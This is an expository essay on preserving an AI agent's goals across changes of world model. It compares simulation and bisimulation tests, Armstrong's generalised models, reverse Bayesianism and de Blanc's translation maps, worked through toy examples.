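The requirement guarantees more when the old model rules out more. Suppose the agent heats the vessel twice. The sensor could report any of nine pairs of labels, but the old model allows only three: warm then warm, warm then hot, and hot then hot. A successor that passes the test can't allow any of the other six. If the old model had been the always-hot one, it would have ruled out eight pairs, and a successor would have had to predict hot then hot.

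At one extreme, any action in the old model can lead to any label. Grumberg and Long similarly check a component that must work in every environment by testing it in a "maximal environment", which can do anything at each step. They prove that this environment simulates every other, so whatever the component does correctly in it, the component also does correctly in the rest. An agent's world model, however, consists mostly of environment. If anything can happen in the old model, every new model passes the simulation test, but no policy can rule out any outcome. The lower bound on utility is then the utility of the worst run that can be described.

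At the other extreme, a deterministic old model can simulate a successor only if the two are bisimilar, so the test fails as soon as the agent learns anything new about what its sensors could show. More generally, the more outcomes the old model excludes, the more the test guarantees, but the more discoveries would make it fail.

But she can choose where to take the risk. For example, she could add bursting to the old model as a possible result of heating, but not of waiting. The may-burst model would then pass, and the agent would still be guaranteed not to burst a vessel as long as it never heated one. But the guaranteed utility of heating once would fall from 3 to −101. Robust decision-making involves the same trade-off, because a larger set of plausible models is more likely to include the true one but gives a weaker bound. The designer also can add only the outcomes she thinks of, and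 the discoveries that worry her most may be the ones she can't anticipate.

### Alarm or veto

An agent that treats the requirement as a veto must reject any new model that fails the test, even if the model is true. This defeats the purpose of letting the agent change its model, which de Blanc considers necessary for a powerful agent. It would also rule out many advances in physics that revealed new possibilities.

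A veto can be dangerous as well as limiting. Suppose heating can burst the vessel. An agent that rejects the may-burst model still believes that heating once guarantees at least 3, so it may heat the vessel and break it. If it had accepted the new model, it would have known about the risk and stopped. If the vessel does burst, no state of the old model fits what the agent has seen, so the agent can't use that model to predict what will happen next.

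The failed test is more useful as a signal that someone must review the agent's goal before the agent acts on the new possibilities. Meanwhile, the agent can use the new model to make predictions. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* notes that people may detect changes in an agent's preferences after such a crisis and fix them safely, or may not notice until something goes wrong. A simulation test could help people detect these changes, because a failure comes with an example. For the may-burst model, the example is a warm vessel that bursts when heated. The designer can then decide how bad that would be, which she had no reason to consider while she believed the old model.

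The agent can keep working during the review. The proof that new runs are old runs used only the moves that can occur under π, so the bounds still hold for any policy whose runs were all possible in the old model. In the may-burst model, never heating is such a policy, and it still guarantees 4. The agent can therefore believe the true model and keep the old guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the heater until the review is over. This doesn't work if every policy could lead to something new, for example if the vessel might burst even when left alone. The designer would then need to have chosen a fallback in advance.

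The test can also raise a false alarm. The new possibility may be harmless, such as the vessel changing colour. Or there may be no new possibility, because simulation is a stricter condition than inclusion of runs. Henzinger, Qadeer and colleagues, in *An assume-guarantee rule for checking simulation*, describe simulation as a sufficient condition for inclusion that is efficient to check. But simulation can fail even when inclusion holds. Suppose that in the old model the first heating puts the vessel into one of two warm states. From one, the next heating always makes it hot, and from the other it stays warm forever. In the new model, the first heating leads to a single warm state, and the second heating decides between the same two futures. Both models allow exactly the same sequences of sensor readings, but neither of the old warm states can match both of the new state's moves, so the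 test fails. A designer can avoid this kind of false alarm by comparing the runs directly, though the computation is much harder.

Missed alarms are harder to deal with. The test still passes when the new model removes a good outcome, when it changes only the probabilities, or when the sensor gives a broken vessel the same reading as a warm one. A designer could check for the first two separately by comparing the best-case and expected utilities of the agent's policies before and after the change. For the third, she would need a better sensor or some other way to describe the difference in terms both models share.

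## Requiring the new model to simulate the old one

In one of the possible new models in the vessel example, heating never makes the vessel hot. That model met the old-simulates-new requirement, even though it removed the only outcome that made heating worthwhile. It would fail the new-simulates-old requirement, which lets the agent add outcomes to its model but not drop any.

The case for requiring the new model to simulate the old one rests on the familiar idea that a better model draws distinctions a worse one missed. A botanist who learns to tell two species of moss apart can still say everything she used to say about moss. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends a similar view of beliefs, in which a person who comes to entertain a new proposition gets better at telling possibilities apart. If learning usually works like this, we have reason to be suspicious of a new model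 that has lost an old possibility.

The case is stronger for goals. If a new model rules out every outcome that an agent's utility function rates highly, all policies score about the same and the function can no longer guide the agent's choices. An agent built to look for a cure shouldn't stop looking because it has adopted, perhaps wrongly, a model in which no cure exists.

### Every old run is a new run

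Suppose N simulates O, and let π be any policy. The proof from the previous section works with the models swapped, so N can copy every run of O under π. Every outcome reachable in O under π is therefore also reachable in N under π.

Grumberg and Long's theorem gives a more general version. With the models swapped, any ∀CTL* statement that holds in N also holds in O. If O has a run that leads to a cure, the statement "no run leads to a cure" is false in O, so it is also false in N.

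If the utility of a run depends only on its labels and actions, the bounds also swap places. The runs of O under π are now a subset of the runs of N, so:

worst_N(π) ≤ worst_O(π) ≤ best_O(π) ≤ best_N(π)

No policy's best case can get worse, so the highest utility the agent can hope for can't fall either.

A new model can meet this requirement even if a plan that used to guarantee an outcome now only makes it possible. For example, moving from model B to model A of the heater meets the requirement, but heating and then waiting once no longer guarantees a warm room. A designer who wants the agent to keep a reliable way of reaching an outcome has to treat failure as something to avoid, and the requirement doesn't preserve avoidance.

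### No limit on the worst case

A battery has two states, sound and ruined, and starts out sound. The agent can charge it or let it rest. In the old model neither action can ruin a sound battery, and a ruined one stays ruined. The new model keeps all these transitions and adds one more, so charging a sound battery can also ruin it. Pairing each state with itself shows that the new model simulates the old.

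Let the utility of a run be 5 if the agent charges the battery and it stays sound, 0 if the agent never charges it and it stays sound, and −L if the battery is ever ruined, where L > 0.

| Policy | Old model: worst | Old model: best | New model: worst | New model: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge once | 5 | 5 | −L | 5 |
| Never charge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best case of charging once stays at 5, while the worst case falls from 5 to −L. No old run reached the ruined state, so the designer could have set L to ten or ten million without changing what the agent did, and she had little reason to choose it carefully. In the new model, the agent's decision depends on L. If charging ruins the battery with probability 1/100, charging once has an expected utility of 4.95 − L/100, which is negative when L exceeds 495. If the old model had contained no ruined state, it would not have supplied a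 value for L at all.

If charging really can ruin batteries, the agent is still better off with the new model, because it can then decide to stop charging. But the new-simulates-old requirement gives no warning when someone should reconsider L. The old-simulates-new requirement would fail here, and its failure would reveal the ruined battery. A failure of the new-simulates-old requirement instead reveals a lost opportunity, such as a vessel that can no longer become hot.

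Some guarantees that an option will stay open also fail. In the old model, the agent can charge an undamaged battery at every point on every run. In the new model, it permanently loses that option once the battery is ruined. Every old history is still possible, but the new model adds histories from which the agent can't recover.

### Old possibilities with tiny probabilities

The requirement is also easy to satisfy without serving its purpose. If a new model N fails the test but shows the same label as O at the start, we can build a larger model that, on the first step, follows N with probability 1 − ε and otherwise moves into a copy of O and stays there. This larger model simulates O, because each state of O can be paired with its copy and the two starting states with each other. Yet under any policy, the probability of any outcome differs from its probability in N by at most ε. If the utilities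 of all runs lie within a range of width D, the policy's expected utilities in the larger model and in N differ by at most εD.

With ε at one in a trillion, the agent would usually act as if it believed N. The cure that N ruled out is possible again in the model, but the agent won't look for it unless the cure is enormously valuable.

De Blanc expects a realistic agent to spread its belief over many ontologies. An agent that leaves a little probability on its old model meets the requirement automatically, without any trickery. To protect a goal in practice, the requirement has to restrict how far the probabilities can move as well as which outcomes are possible. Stuart Armstrong's account of model refinement and the decision theory of growing awareness both deal with probabilities.

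### Armstrong's generalised models

Armstrong wanted a description of models broad enough to cover a gas law, a causal graph and a program that predicts its next observation. In his view, all of these let one infer some facts from others, at least with some probability. He defines a *generalised model* as a triple M = (F, E, Q).

F is a set of features. Each feature has a name, such as "room temperature", and a set of possible values, such as the positive numbers. A feature may take several values at once, or none, for instance if the room doesn't exist. A world specifies which values every feature takes. E is the set of worlds that the model covers, which Armstrong calls environments. Q assigns probabilities to sets of environments, so Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability of E₁ given E₂. Q may be undefined for some sets, because a model can use a gas law to relate pressure to temperature without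 including the probability of each temperature.

A model M\* = (F\*, E\*, Q\*) refines M if there is a surjective partial function r: E\* → E and the new probabilities are at least as good as the old. "Surjective" means that every old environment has at least one new counterpart. "Partial" means that some new environments may have no old counterpart. Because r is a function, each new environment has at most one old counterpart, so the new model can't merge two old environments into one.

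To compare the probabilities, Armstrong translates the new ones back into old terms:

Q\*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q\*(r⁻¹(E₁) | r⁻¹(E₂))

Here r⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all new environments whose counterparts lie in E₁. M\* is a refinement if Q\*₀ is at least as good as Q by some standard that combines accuracy and simplicity. Armstrong doesn't specify the standard.

The function r maps from the new model to the old one, as de Blanc's translation does. An agent can therefore apply an old reward function to a new environment by looking up that environment's old counterpart, although a reward may have several conflicting interpretations after a refinement.

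### From the ideal gas law to van der Waals

One of Armstrong's examples begins with a model of gas in rooms and tubes. Its features are pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount of substance n. Q is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where R is now the gas constant. E contains only conditions near standard temperature and pressure, where the law works well for every gas.

The new model uses the van der Waals equation:

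(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant b is the volume taken up by one mole of the gas's own molecules, and a measures how strongly the molecules attract each other. Both vary from gas to gas, and the table uses standard textbook values. Armstrong adds only the molecular volume as a new feature, but calculating a pressure requires both constants.

| Gas | One mole in 22.41 litres at 0 °C | One mole in 1 litre at 27 °C |
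|---|---|---|
| Any gas, by the ideal law | 1.000 atm | 24.6 atm |
| Helium, by van der Waals | 1.001 atm | 25.2 atm |
| Carbon dioxide, by van der Waals | 0.995 atm | 22.1 atm |

The function r drops the new features. It is surjective because each old environment reappears in the new model with more detail. For example, a litre of gas at standard conditions becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on, all of which map back to the same old environment. It is partial because E\* can also include conditions like those in the last column, which the old model doesn't cover because the ideal law is too inaccurate there. Under the old conditions, the van der Waals predictions averaged over the different gases are at least as accurate as the ideal ones, so the new model is a refinement.

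### How close refinement comes to simulation

Generalised models have no actions or transitions, so it takes an argument to show that refinement resembles simulation. One argument treats each complete history of a transition system as an environment, with the label and the action at each step as its features. If N simulates O, every history of O is also a history of N. The partial function from N's histories to O's that sends each shared history to itself is then surjective, as refinement requires.

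The converse doesn't hold. The definition doesn't require r to respect the features that the two models share, and for finite models a surjective partial function exists whenever E\* has at least as many members as E. Requiring r to preserve labels and actions would ensure that every old history is also a new one, but simulation is still stricter than that, as the example of the vessel with two kinds of warm state showed.

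The gap is larger for the probabilities, because Armstrong lets the new ones differ from the old as long as they are better. In another of his examples, a model of refraction uses the angle of a light ray where it should use the sine of the angle. Correcting this changes neither the features nor the environments, so r maps every environment to itself. For light that enters water at 60 degrees to the vertical, the old model predicts an angle of about 45 degrees and the new one about 41. The environment with the 45-degree ray is still in E\*, but if the law is exact, its probability has fallen from 1 to 0.

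This counts as a refinement, but if the labels are exact angles, the new model doesn't simulate the old one. The same is true in the gas example. For a tank of carbon dioxide at 0 °C, the old model predicts 1.000 atmospheres and the new one predicts 0.995, so neither can match the other on an exact gauge. If the gauge reads to the nearest tenth, both models predict a reading of 1.0.

A refined model can therefore still describe every old situation while treating some of them as impossible. This sensibly allows for corrections, but it also means that refinement doesn't guarantee reachability, since the new model may assign zero probability to the outcome the agent was working towards.

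### Which relations between models should count

Armstrong later recast generalised models as a category. In mathematics, a category consists of objects and of arrows between them, called morphisms, which one can compose end to end. Here the objects are generalised models. A morphism from M₀ to M₁ is a relation r between their environments such that, for every set A of environments in M₀:

Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A))

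where r(A) is the set of everything related to a member of A. The same must hold in the other direction. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the links between environments, so that r(A) must receive at least as much as A sends out.

He then restates refinement in these terms. The function r must be a morphism from (F\*, E\*, Q′) to M for some distribution Q′ on the new environments, and Q\* must improve on Q′. For finite models with Q defined everywhere, the morphism condition excludes nothing that surjectivity allowed, because one can always build a suitable Q′ by dividing the probability of each old environment equally among its new counterparts and giving zero to new environments that have no counterpart. How much the definition requires beyond surjectivity therefore depends almost entirely on what "improve" means.

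Taken strictly, the condition also excludes ordinary learning. Suppose a model gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, and the agent then sees heads and deletes the tails environment. Tails had probability 1/2 and is now related to nothing in the new model, so the condition would require 1/2 ≤ 0. Armstrong wanted his category to include updates of this kind, and he then studied several looser "imperfect morphisms".

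A category theorist argues that none of these versions captures the changes of model that matter. One reason is that under a relation, two environments are either compatible or not, whereas features are usually linked by probabilities, so one relation can fit many different joint distributions. The critic suggests replacing relations with morphisms that are joint distributions over the features of both models. One could then recover each model's own probabilities by averaging over the other's features, though the critic concedes that this may not be possible when Q is only partly defined.

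The critic still expects that a sensible class of morphisms exists, but is certain that nobody has identified it. Once someone does, it might be possible to prove that some ways of updating a model are safe, or that some must fail. Until then, the requirement that the new model refine the old one is not precisely defined.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Decision theorists have studied a parallel question about belief. Ordinary Bayesian updating moves probability around among possibilities that a person has already considered, so it gives no guidance when a new one occurs to her. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the relative likelihoods of the old events should stay the same. If P gives her probabilities before the discovery and P⁺ gives them afterwards, then for old events A and B:

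P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B)

They add the axiom that her ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts she is considering. So her attitude to familiar risks, like her relative beliefs, stays the same after the discovery.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates the rule with tomorrow's weather. Someone gives cold rain a probability of 0.4 and cold snow 0.1, and then realises that it might be misty instead. If she gives mist 0.2, she must divide the remaining 0.8 among the old possibilities in their old proportions. Cold rain gets 0.32 and cold snow 0.08, so cold rain is still four times as likely as cold snow. The philosopher Richard Bradley defends this as the conservative way to change one's mind, because merely thinking of mist gives no reason to reconsider how likely rain is compared with snow.

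Reverse Bayesianism is stricter than requiring the new model to simulate the old one, because it preserves the odds between old possibilities as well as the possibilities themselves. But it doesn't fix their total probability. If mist gets 0.99, cold rain can fall to 0.004 and cold snow to 0.001 without breaking the rule, because the odds between them are still 4 to 1.

### The other tenant

Mahtani's main objection starts with a guest in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. In the morning the guest hears singing from the shower. She thinks the singer must be the landlord or Bob, and gives each a probability of 0.5. As far as she knows, Bob is the only tenant, so she also gives a probability of 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant.

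"Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equally probable before, so reverse Bayesianism requires them to be equally probable now. But if the other tenant is singing, then a tenant is singing and Bob isn't. The two claims can stay equally probable only if the guest gives the other tenant's singing a probability of zero, which means the guest can't believe in the new possibility to any degree, even after thinking of it.

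Restricting the rule to claims that exclude each other doesn't help. The landlord and a tenant were equally likely, and together they still cover every case, so each must stay at 0.5. The landlord and Bob were also equally likely, so Bob must be at 0.5 as well, which again leaves no probability for the other tenant.

The natural response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and let the probability of a tenant rise. Mahtani's second case shows that protecting the more specific claims does not work as a general rule. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She then learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. She should keep heads and tails equally likely and lower the probability of a lion. In the table, the new possibility has probability 0.2 in both cases.

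| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The two cases have exactly the same form. In each, two descriptions that were equivalent in the old model are no longer equivalent in the new one. No rule based only on the old probabilities and the logical relations between the claims can give the right answer in both cases.

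In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson object to the rule on different grounds. They argue that a new possibility can itself change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house when she had said she would be working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him. He had never thought of this, and it makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. Their scientific example is special relativity, which nineteenth-century physicists had not considered. Once physicists became aware of it and accepted it, they changed their relative confidence in old claims about whether a moving observer would measure a different speed of light.

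They therefore restrict the rule to pairs of claims between which the new possibility is evidentially neutral. Mahtani shows that this works for the singer but not for the coin. Since Stonehenge excludes both heads and a lion, the restricted rule keeps those two equally probable. Any probability given to Stonehenge then comes equally from both, so the probability of heads on a fair coin drops below one half.

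### What the defenders reply

Bradley accepts Mahtani's objection and favours the solution in Joe Roussos's *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), which separates two stages. A person must first settle how her old possibilities translate into the new set, and only then can a rule such as reverse Bayesianism fix the probabilities. In the shower case, the old possibility "not the landlord" becomes "Bob", and the other tenant is an addition. In the coin case, the old possibility "not heads" becomes "a lion or Stonehenge", so the discovery splits it. The rule gives a consistent answer for either translation, and leads to a contradiction only if someone uses both at once.

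This removes the contradiction, but the hard part, choosing a translation, now comes before the rule applies. Bradley acknowledges that reverse Bayesianism still needs an account of why one translation is better than another in a given case. The form of the old model can't provide that account, because it was the same in both cases. People choose the right translation because they know something about coins and shared flats.

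Mahtani thinks this extra knowledge lies in attitudes the person already had towards possibilities she wasn't consciously considering. A guest on her first visit to what looks like a shared home would hardly be surprised to find another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. Bradley doubts that such dispositions can justify a belief. Someone who has never heard of a quetzal might be disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with q, but that gives her no reason to think there is a 50 per cent chance that quetzals can fly.

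Other defenders break the change into two steps. The person first adds the new possibility without changing the old odds, then changes those odds in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step hard to justify, because the person has received no further evidence. Pettigrew (2022) concludes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that rationality constrains how people respond to growing awareness much less than how they respond to new evidence.

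The dispute shows that any rule against losing old possibilities assumes someone has already decided what each one has become. In a simulation requirement, the choice of labels settles this. If the old state is labeled "Bob", the new model must still allow Bob to sing. If it is labeled "tenant", the new model passes as long as the other tenant can sing, even if it rules Bob out. Nothing in the old model favors either label, because both marked the same state there.

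Karni and Vierø, who introduced reverse Bayesianism, have also relaxed its requirement that old possibilities survive. In the more general theory of Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), discovering a new consequence may nullify states that the person had considered possible. The theory can therefore cover discoveries that rule something out, as many in physics do, but it no longer guarantees that an outcome the person hoped for remains possible.

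## Requiring both directions, exactly or approximately

A designer who worries about both new dangers and lost opportunities could require simulation in both directions. For many pairs of models, the second requirement adds nothing, because a simulation in one direction implies one in the other.

### When one direction gives both

The direction of a simulation matters only if some action in the simulating model has more than one possible outcome. A deterministic model has only one outcome for each action, so if it simulates another model in which every action is available, the two are bisimilar.

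If the old and new models are both deterministic, the two one-way requirements are equivalent. A deterministic model turns each sequence of actions into exactly one sequence of labels, so a simulation in either direction exists if and only if every sequence of actions gives the same labels in both models.

The direction still matters if only the old model is deterministic. The agent can meet the new-simulates-old requirement by adding outcomes to the new model, but under the old-simulates-new requirement it could never depart from the old model's predictions.

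### Models that give exact probabilities

A model that gives every outcome an exact probability behaves like a deterministic one in this respect, even if it is very uncertain about what will happen next. The simplest such model is a Markov chain, which has no actions and gives each state a probability of moving to each other state. Jonsson and Larsen developed an early way of comparing probabilistic models in *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes* (1991). Hasuo's *Generic Forward and Backward Simulations II* sets out the standard definition of simulation for Markov chains, which is named after Jonsson and Larsen.

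Suppose R pairs state b of chain B with state a of chain A. For A to simulate B, b and a must have the same label, and their transition probabilities must split into matching shares. Each share Δ(b′, a′) matches part of b's probability of moving to b′ with an equal part of a's probability of moving to a′. The shares for each b′ must add up to b's probability of moving there, and the shares for each a′ must add up to a's probability of moving there. A share can be positive only if R pairs b′ with a′.

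The definition also covers chains that lose probability, where the probabilities of a state's moves add up to less than 1. The remainder is the chance of getting stuck. B's lost probability may match any move of A, but A's lost probability may not match a move of B. Hasuo identifies this as the only asymmetry between the two chains.

If neither chain loses probability, the asymmetry has no effect. Every share then links a move of B to a move of A, so the same shares, read in reverse, show that B simulates A. R is therefore a bisimulation, as in the deterministic case. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) calls such a division a "coupling", meaning a joint distribution whose marginals are the two original distributions.

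The argument extends to models with actions. *Flow Faster* (Zhang, Hermanns and colleagues, 2008) defines simulation for these models, including Markov decision processes, in which an action in a given state has at most one distribution over next states, with probabilities that add up to 1. If every action is available in every state, each action has exactly one distribution in each state, and the proof for Markov chains works for each action separately. De Blanc's models are of this kind once one splits states to represent noisy sensors. So if all of an agent's models give exact probabilities, it makes no difference which model has to simulate the other.

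The test also becomes much harder to pass when the models include probabilities. Model A of the heater simulates model B as long as A includes only the possibilities that a warm room stays warm or goes cold after a wait. Suppose A now gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. In B, a freshly heated room is certain to stay warm for one wait, so A's warm outcomes would need a total probability of 1 to match, but they have only 1/2. Changing A's probabilities would not help, because A's single warm state has to match both of B's warm states, and the probability of staying warm is 1 in one of them and 0 in the other.

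Direction matters again if a model leaves the probabilities open. Jonsson and Larsen attach a set of allowed probabilities to each transition of a specification. Fecher, Leucker and Wolf (2006) use intervals in *Don't Know in Probabilistic Systems*. In their definition, the simulating model must match every distribution the other model allows, but it may also allow others that have no match. If A allows any chance of staying warm between 0 and 1, A again simulates B, but B doesn't simulate A.

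Probability intervals could repair a weakness of the plain old-simulates-new requirement, which a new model can pass while changing every probability. A designer could set an upper limit of 1/100 in the old model on the probability that heating bursts a vessel. The agent could then learn the exact figure, and the new model would fail the test only if that figure were above the limit. Fecher and colleagues prove that the simulating model's lowest probability of reaching a given labelled state is also a lower bound for the model it simulates, so a guaranteed minimum chance of success in the old model also holds in the new one.

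### What an exact match in both directions protects

If each model simulates the other, both allow the same histories, so every policy has the same best and worst case in both. But this does not protect every goal. Suppose a pump is either jammed or running, and the agent's only action is to restart it. In the old model, restarting a jammed pump may get it running or leave it jammed, and a running pump keeps running. The new model distinguishes a loose jam from a seized one. Restarting a loose jam may get the pump running, leave the jam loose or make it seize, and a seized pump never runs again.

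Each model simulates the other, because the old model's jammed state can match both kinds of jam, and the new model's loose jam can do everything the old jam could. But in the old model the agent always has some chance of getting the pump running, while in the new model it may lose that chance permanently. This difference matters to a designer who wants the agent to be able to recover from anything.

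A bisimulation would reject the new model. When the new pump seizes, the old pump can only match the move by staying jammed. The old pump can then start running, which the seized pump can't match. More generally, if every state the agent can reach in the old model has some way back to a running pump, a bisimulation requires the same of every state the agent can reach in the new model, because it pairs each of them with a reachable old state whose moves the new model must match.

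But an exact bisimulation leaves the agent almost nothing to learn. If both models give probabilities, bisimilar models give every history the same probability under every policy, so no sequence of sensor readings could favour the new one. The agent might still switch because the new model is simpler or faster to compute, but not because the old model's predictions had turned out to be wrong, which is the usual reason for changing a model.

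### De Blanc's translation maps

De Blanc therefore asks only for an approximate bisimulation. His old model, O₀, has n₀ states, and his new model, O₁, has n₁. Tˣ is the transition matrix for action x, with a column for each current state and a row for each next state. A is the matrix of sensor probabilities. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new versions of each matrix.

The method looks for a translation map φ from new states to old ones. The map is random, so it turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and one can write it as a matrix with n₀ rows and n₁ columns. The agent can then evaluate a new state by averaging the old utilities:

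(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ U(i)·φᵢⱼ

Here φᵢⱼ is the probability that φ gives to old state i when the agent is in new state j.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning the same apart from those names, φ should match the corresponding states. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to such a matching. He reasons that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other model.

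To measure the resemblance, he adds a second random map, from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it needn't be a true inverse. We can then use the old model to predict the result of an action in the new one by translating the current new state into old terms with φ, applying the old transition matrix T₀ˣ, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. Together these steps give the matrix φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. Similarly, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.

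De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where outcomes with pᵢ = 0 contribute nothing. The divergence is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. If p makes an outcome certain and q gives it a probability of 0.36, the divergence is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. It is infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For two matrices, one adds up the divergences of the columns.

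The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make the following total as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

The sensor terms here follow De Blanc's verbal description, in which A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀. His printed formula instead compares A₁ with φ⁻¹A₀φ and A₀ with φA₁φ⁻¹, but these products are generally undefined. For example, with three sensor readings and four old states, A₀φ has three rows, but φ⁻¹ can left-multiply only a matrix with four rows.

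The two sums over actions correspond to the two one-way requirements. D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) is large when the new model gives high probability to a move that is unlikely under the translated old model, and infinite when the new model allows a move that has zero probability under the old one. This is a graded version of requiring the old model to simulate the new. D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) penalises the new model for giving too little probability to moves of the old one.

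Even a finite total doesn't imply a simulation in either direction. A simulation follows a pair of states through a whole run, but each of these terms covers only a single move, starting from a newly translated state.

### A corridor with one more square than expected

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. Its sensor reports whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

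Each column of this table describes one square of the old corridor. The first four rows are the matrix T₀ᴿ for moving right, and the last three are A₀.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right leads to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right leads to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right leads to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right leads to 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor reads "left end" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
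| Sensor reads "neither" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor reads "right end" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix for moving left, T₀ᴸ, has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The matrices for the new corridor follow the same pattern with a fifth square, and the sensor reads "neither" in squares 2, 3 and 4.

Neither corridor simulates the other. Both are deterministic, so one sequence of actions that gives different readings proves this. Starting from the left end, three moves to the right take the agent to the right end of the old corridor but only to square 4 of the new one, where the sensor reads "neither". The same is true for any choice of starting squares, because the agent can first reach the left end of either corridor by moving left four times. Any exact simulation requirement would therefore forbid this revision, although a coarser model with only two ends and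 a middle would simulate both corridors.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | New square 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

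The ends of the new corridor translate into the ends of the old one, and the new middle square is about equally likely to be either of the old interior squares. The map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, was:

| | Old square 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New square 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
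| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Reading them through φ gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

### How good the match is

The models match much less well than the result suggests. Suppose the agent is in the middle of the new corridor and moves right, which takes it to square 4. To predict this with the old model, we first use φ to map the agent's position to old square 2 or 3. Moving right then leads to old square 3 or 4, which φ⁻¹ maps back to the new corridor. The prediction gives new square 4 a probability of only about 0.36, compared with about 0.50 for square 5 and 0.14 for square 3.

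On the reported maps, the old model's errors in predicting the new one add about 5.3 to De Blanc's total, and the new model's errors in predicting the old one add about 1.6. The sensor terms add less than 0.02. Reproducing the distinctions of a five-square model in a four-square one is harder than the reverse.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is roughly true for the old squares, which return to themselves with probabilities of 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1. (One entry in his printed product is 0.137, but multiplying the maps gives 0.001.) It is less true for the new squares, whose probabilities are 1, 0.715, 0.276, 0.715 and 1. For any choice of maps, the five new probabilities have the same sum as the four old ones, which is at most 4, so they can't all be close to 1.

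The goal survives because all the errors are in the interior of the corridor and the goal concerns only the right end. The sensor also reads "right end" only there. It always gives that reading in new square 5, and old square 4 is the only old state with that reading, so the sensor terms penalise any φ that translates square 5 into something else. The designer could have avoided the ontological crisis by telling the agent to seek that reading.

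A goal about an interior square is a harder test. Suppose the agent wanted to stand on old square 3. Translating this goal through φ gives the new squares values of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. Old square 3 was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the new model, square 4 is one step from the right end and square 3 is two steps from the left end. The map gives square 4 full value and square 3 about half, but nothing in either model shows which description the designer cared about.

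### Guarantees from an approximate match

De Blanc doesn't prove that a low total guarantees anything about the agent's behaviour, but other kinds of approximate bisimulation do support such a guarantee. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compares several of them for Markov chains. In one simple version, paired states must have the same label, and their next moves must be matched so that they lead to paired states with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the agent runs the same policy in both models, the two histories then agree for k moves with a probability of at least 1 − kε. If utility depends only on those moves and lies within a range of width D, the policy's expected utilities in the two models differ by at most kεD.

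With ε = 1/1,000 and 50 moves, an outcome the agent was sure to avoid in the old model can have a probability of up to 5 per cent in the new one. If utilities range from −100 to 10, expected utility can change by up to 5.5. The guarantee of avoidance therefore no longer carries over, and the remaining bound is useful only if the worst outcome isn't too bad and the agent doesn't run for too long.

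*Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) proves that its version of approximate bisimulation becomes exact when the tolerance is zero. Finding which of n states match within a given tolerance takes on the order of n⁷ steps, so checking large models is slow even when the tolerance is fixed in advance.

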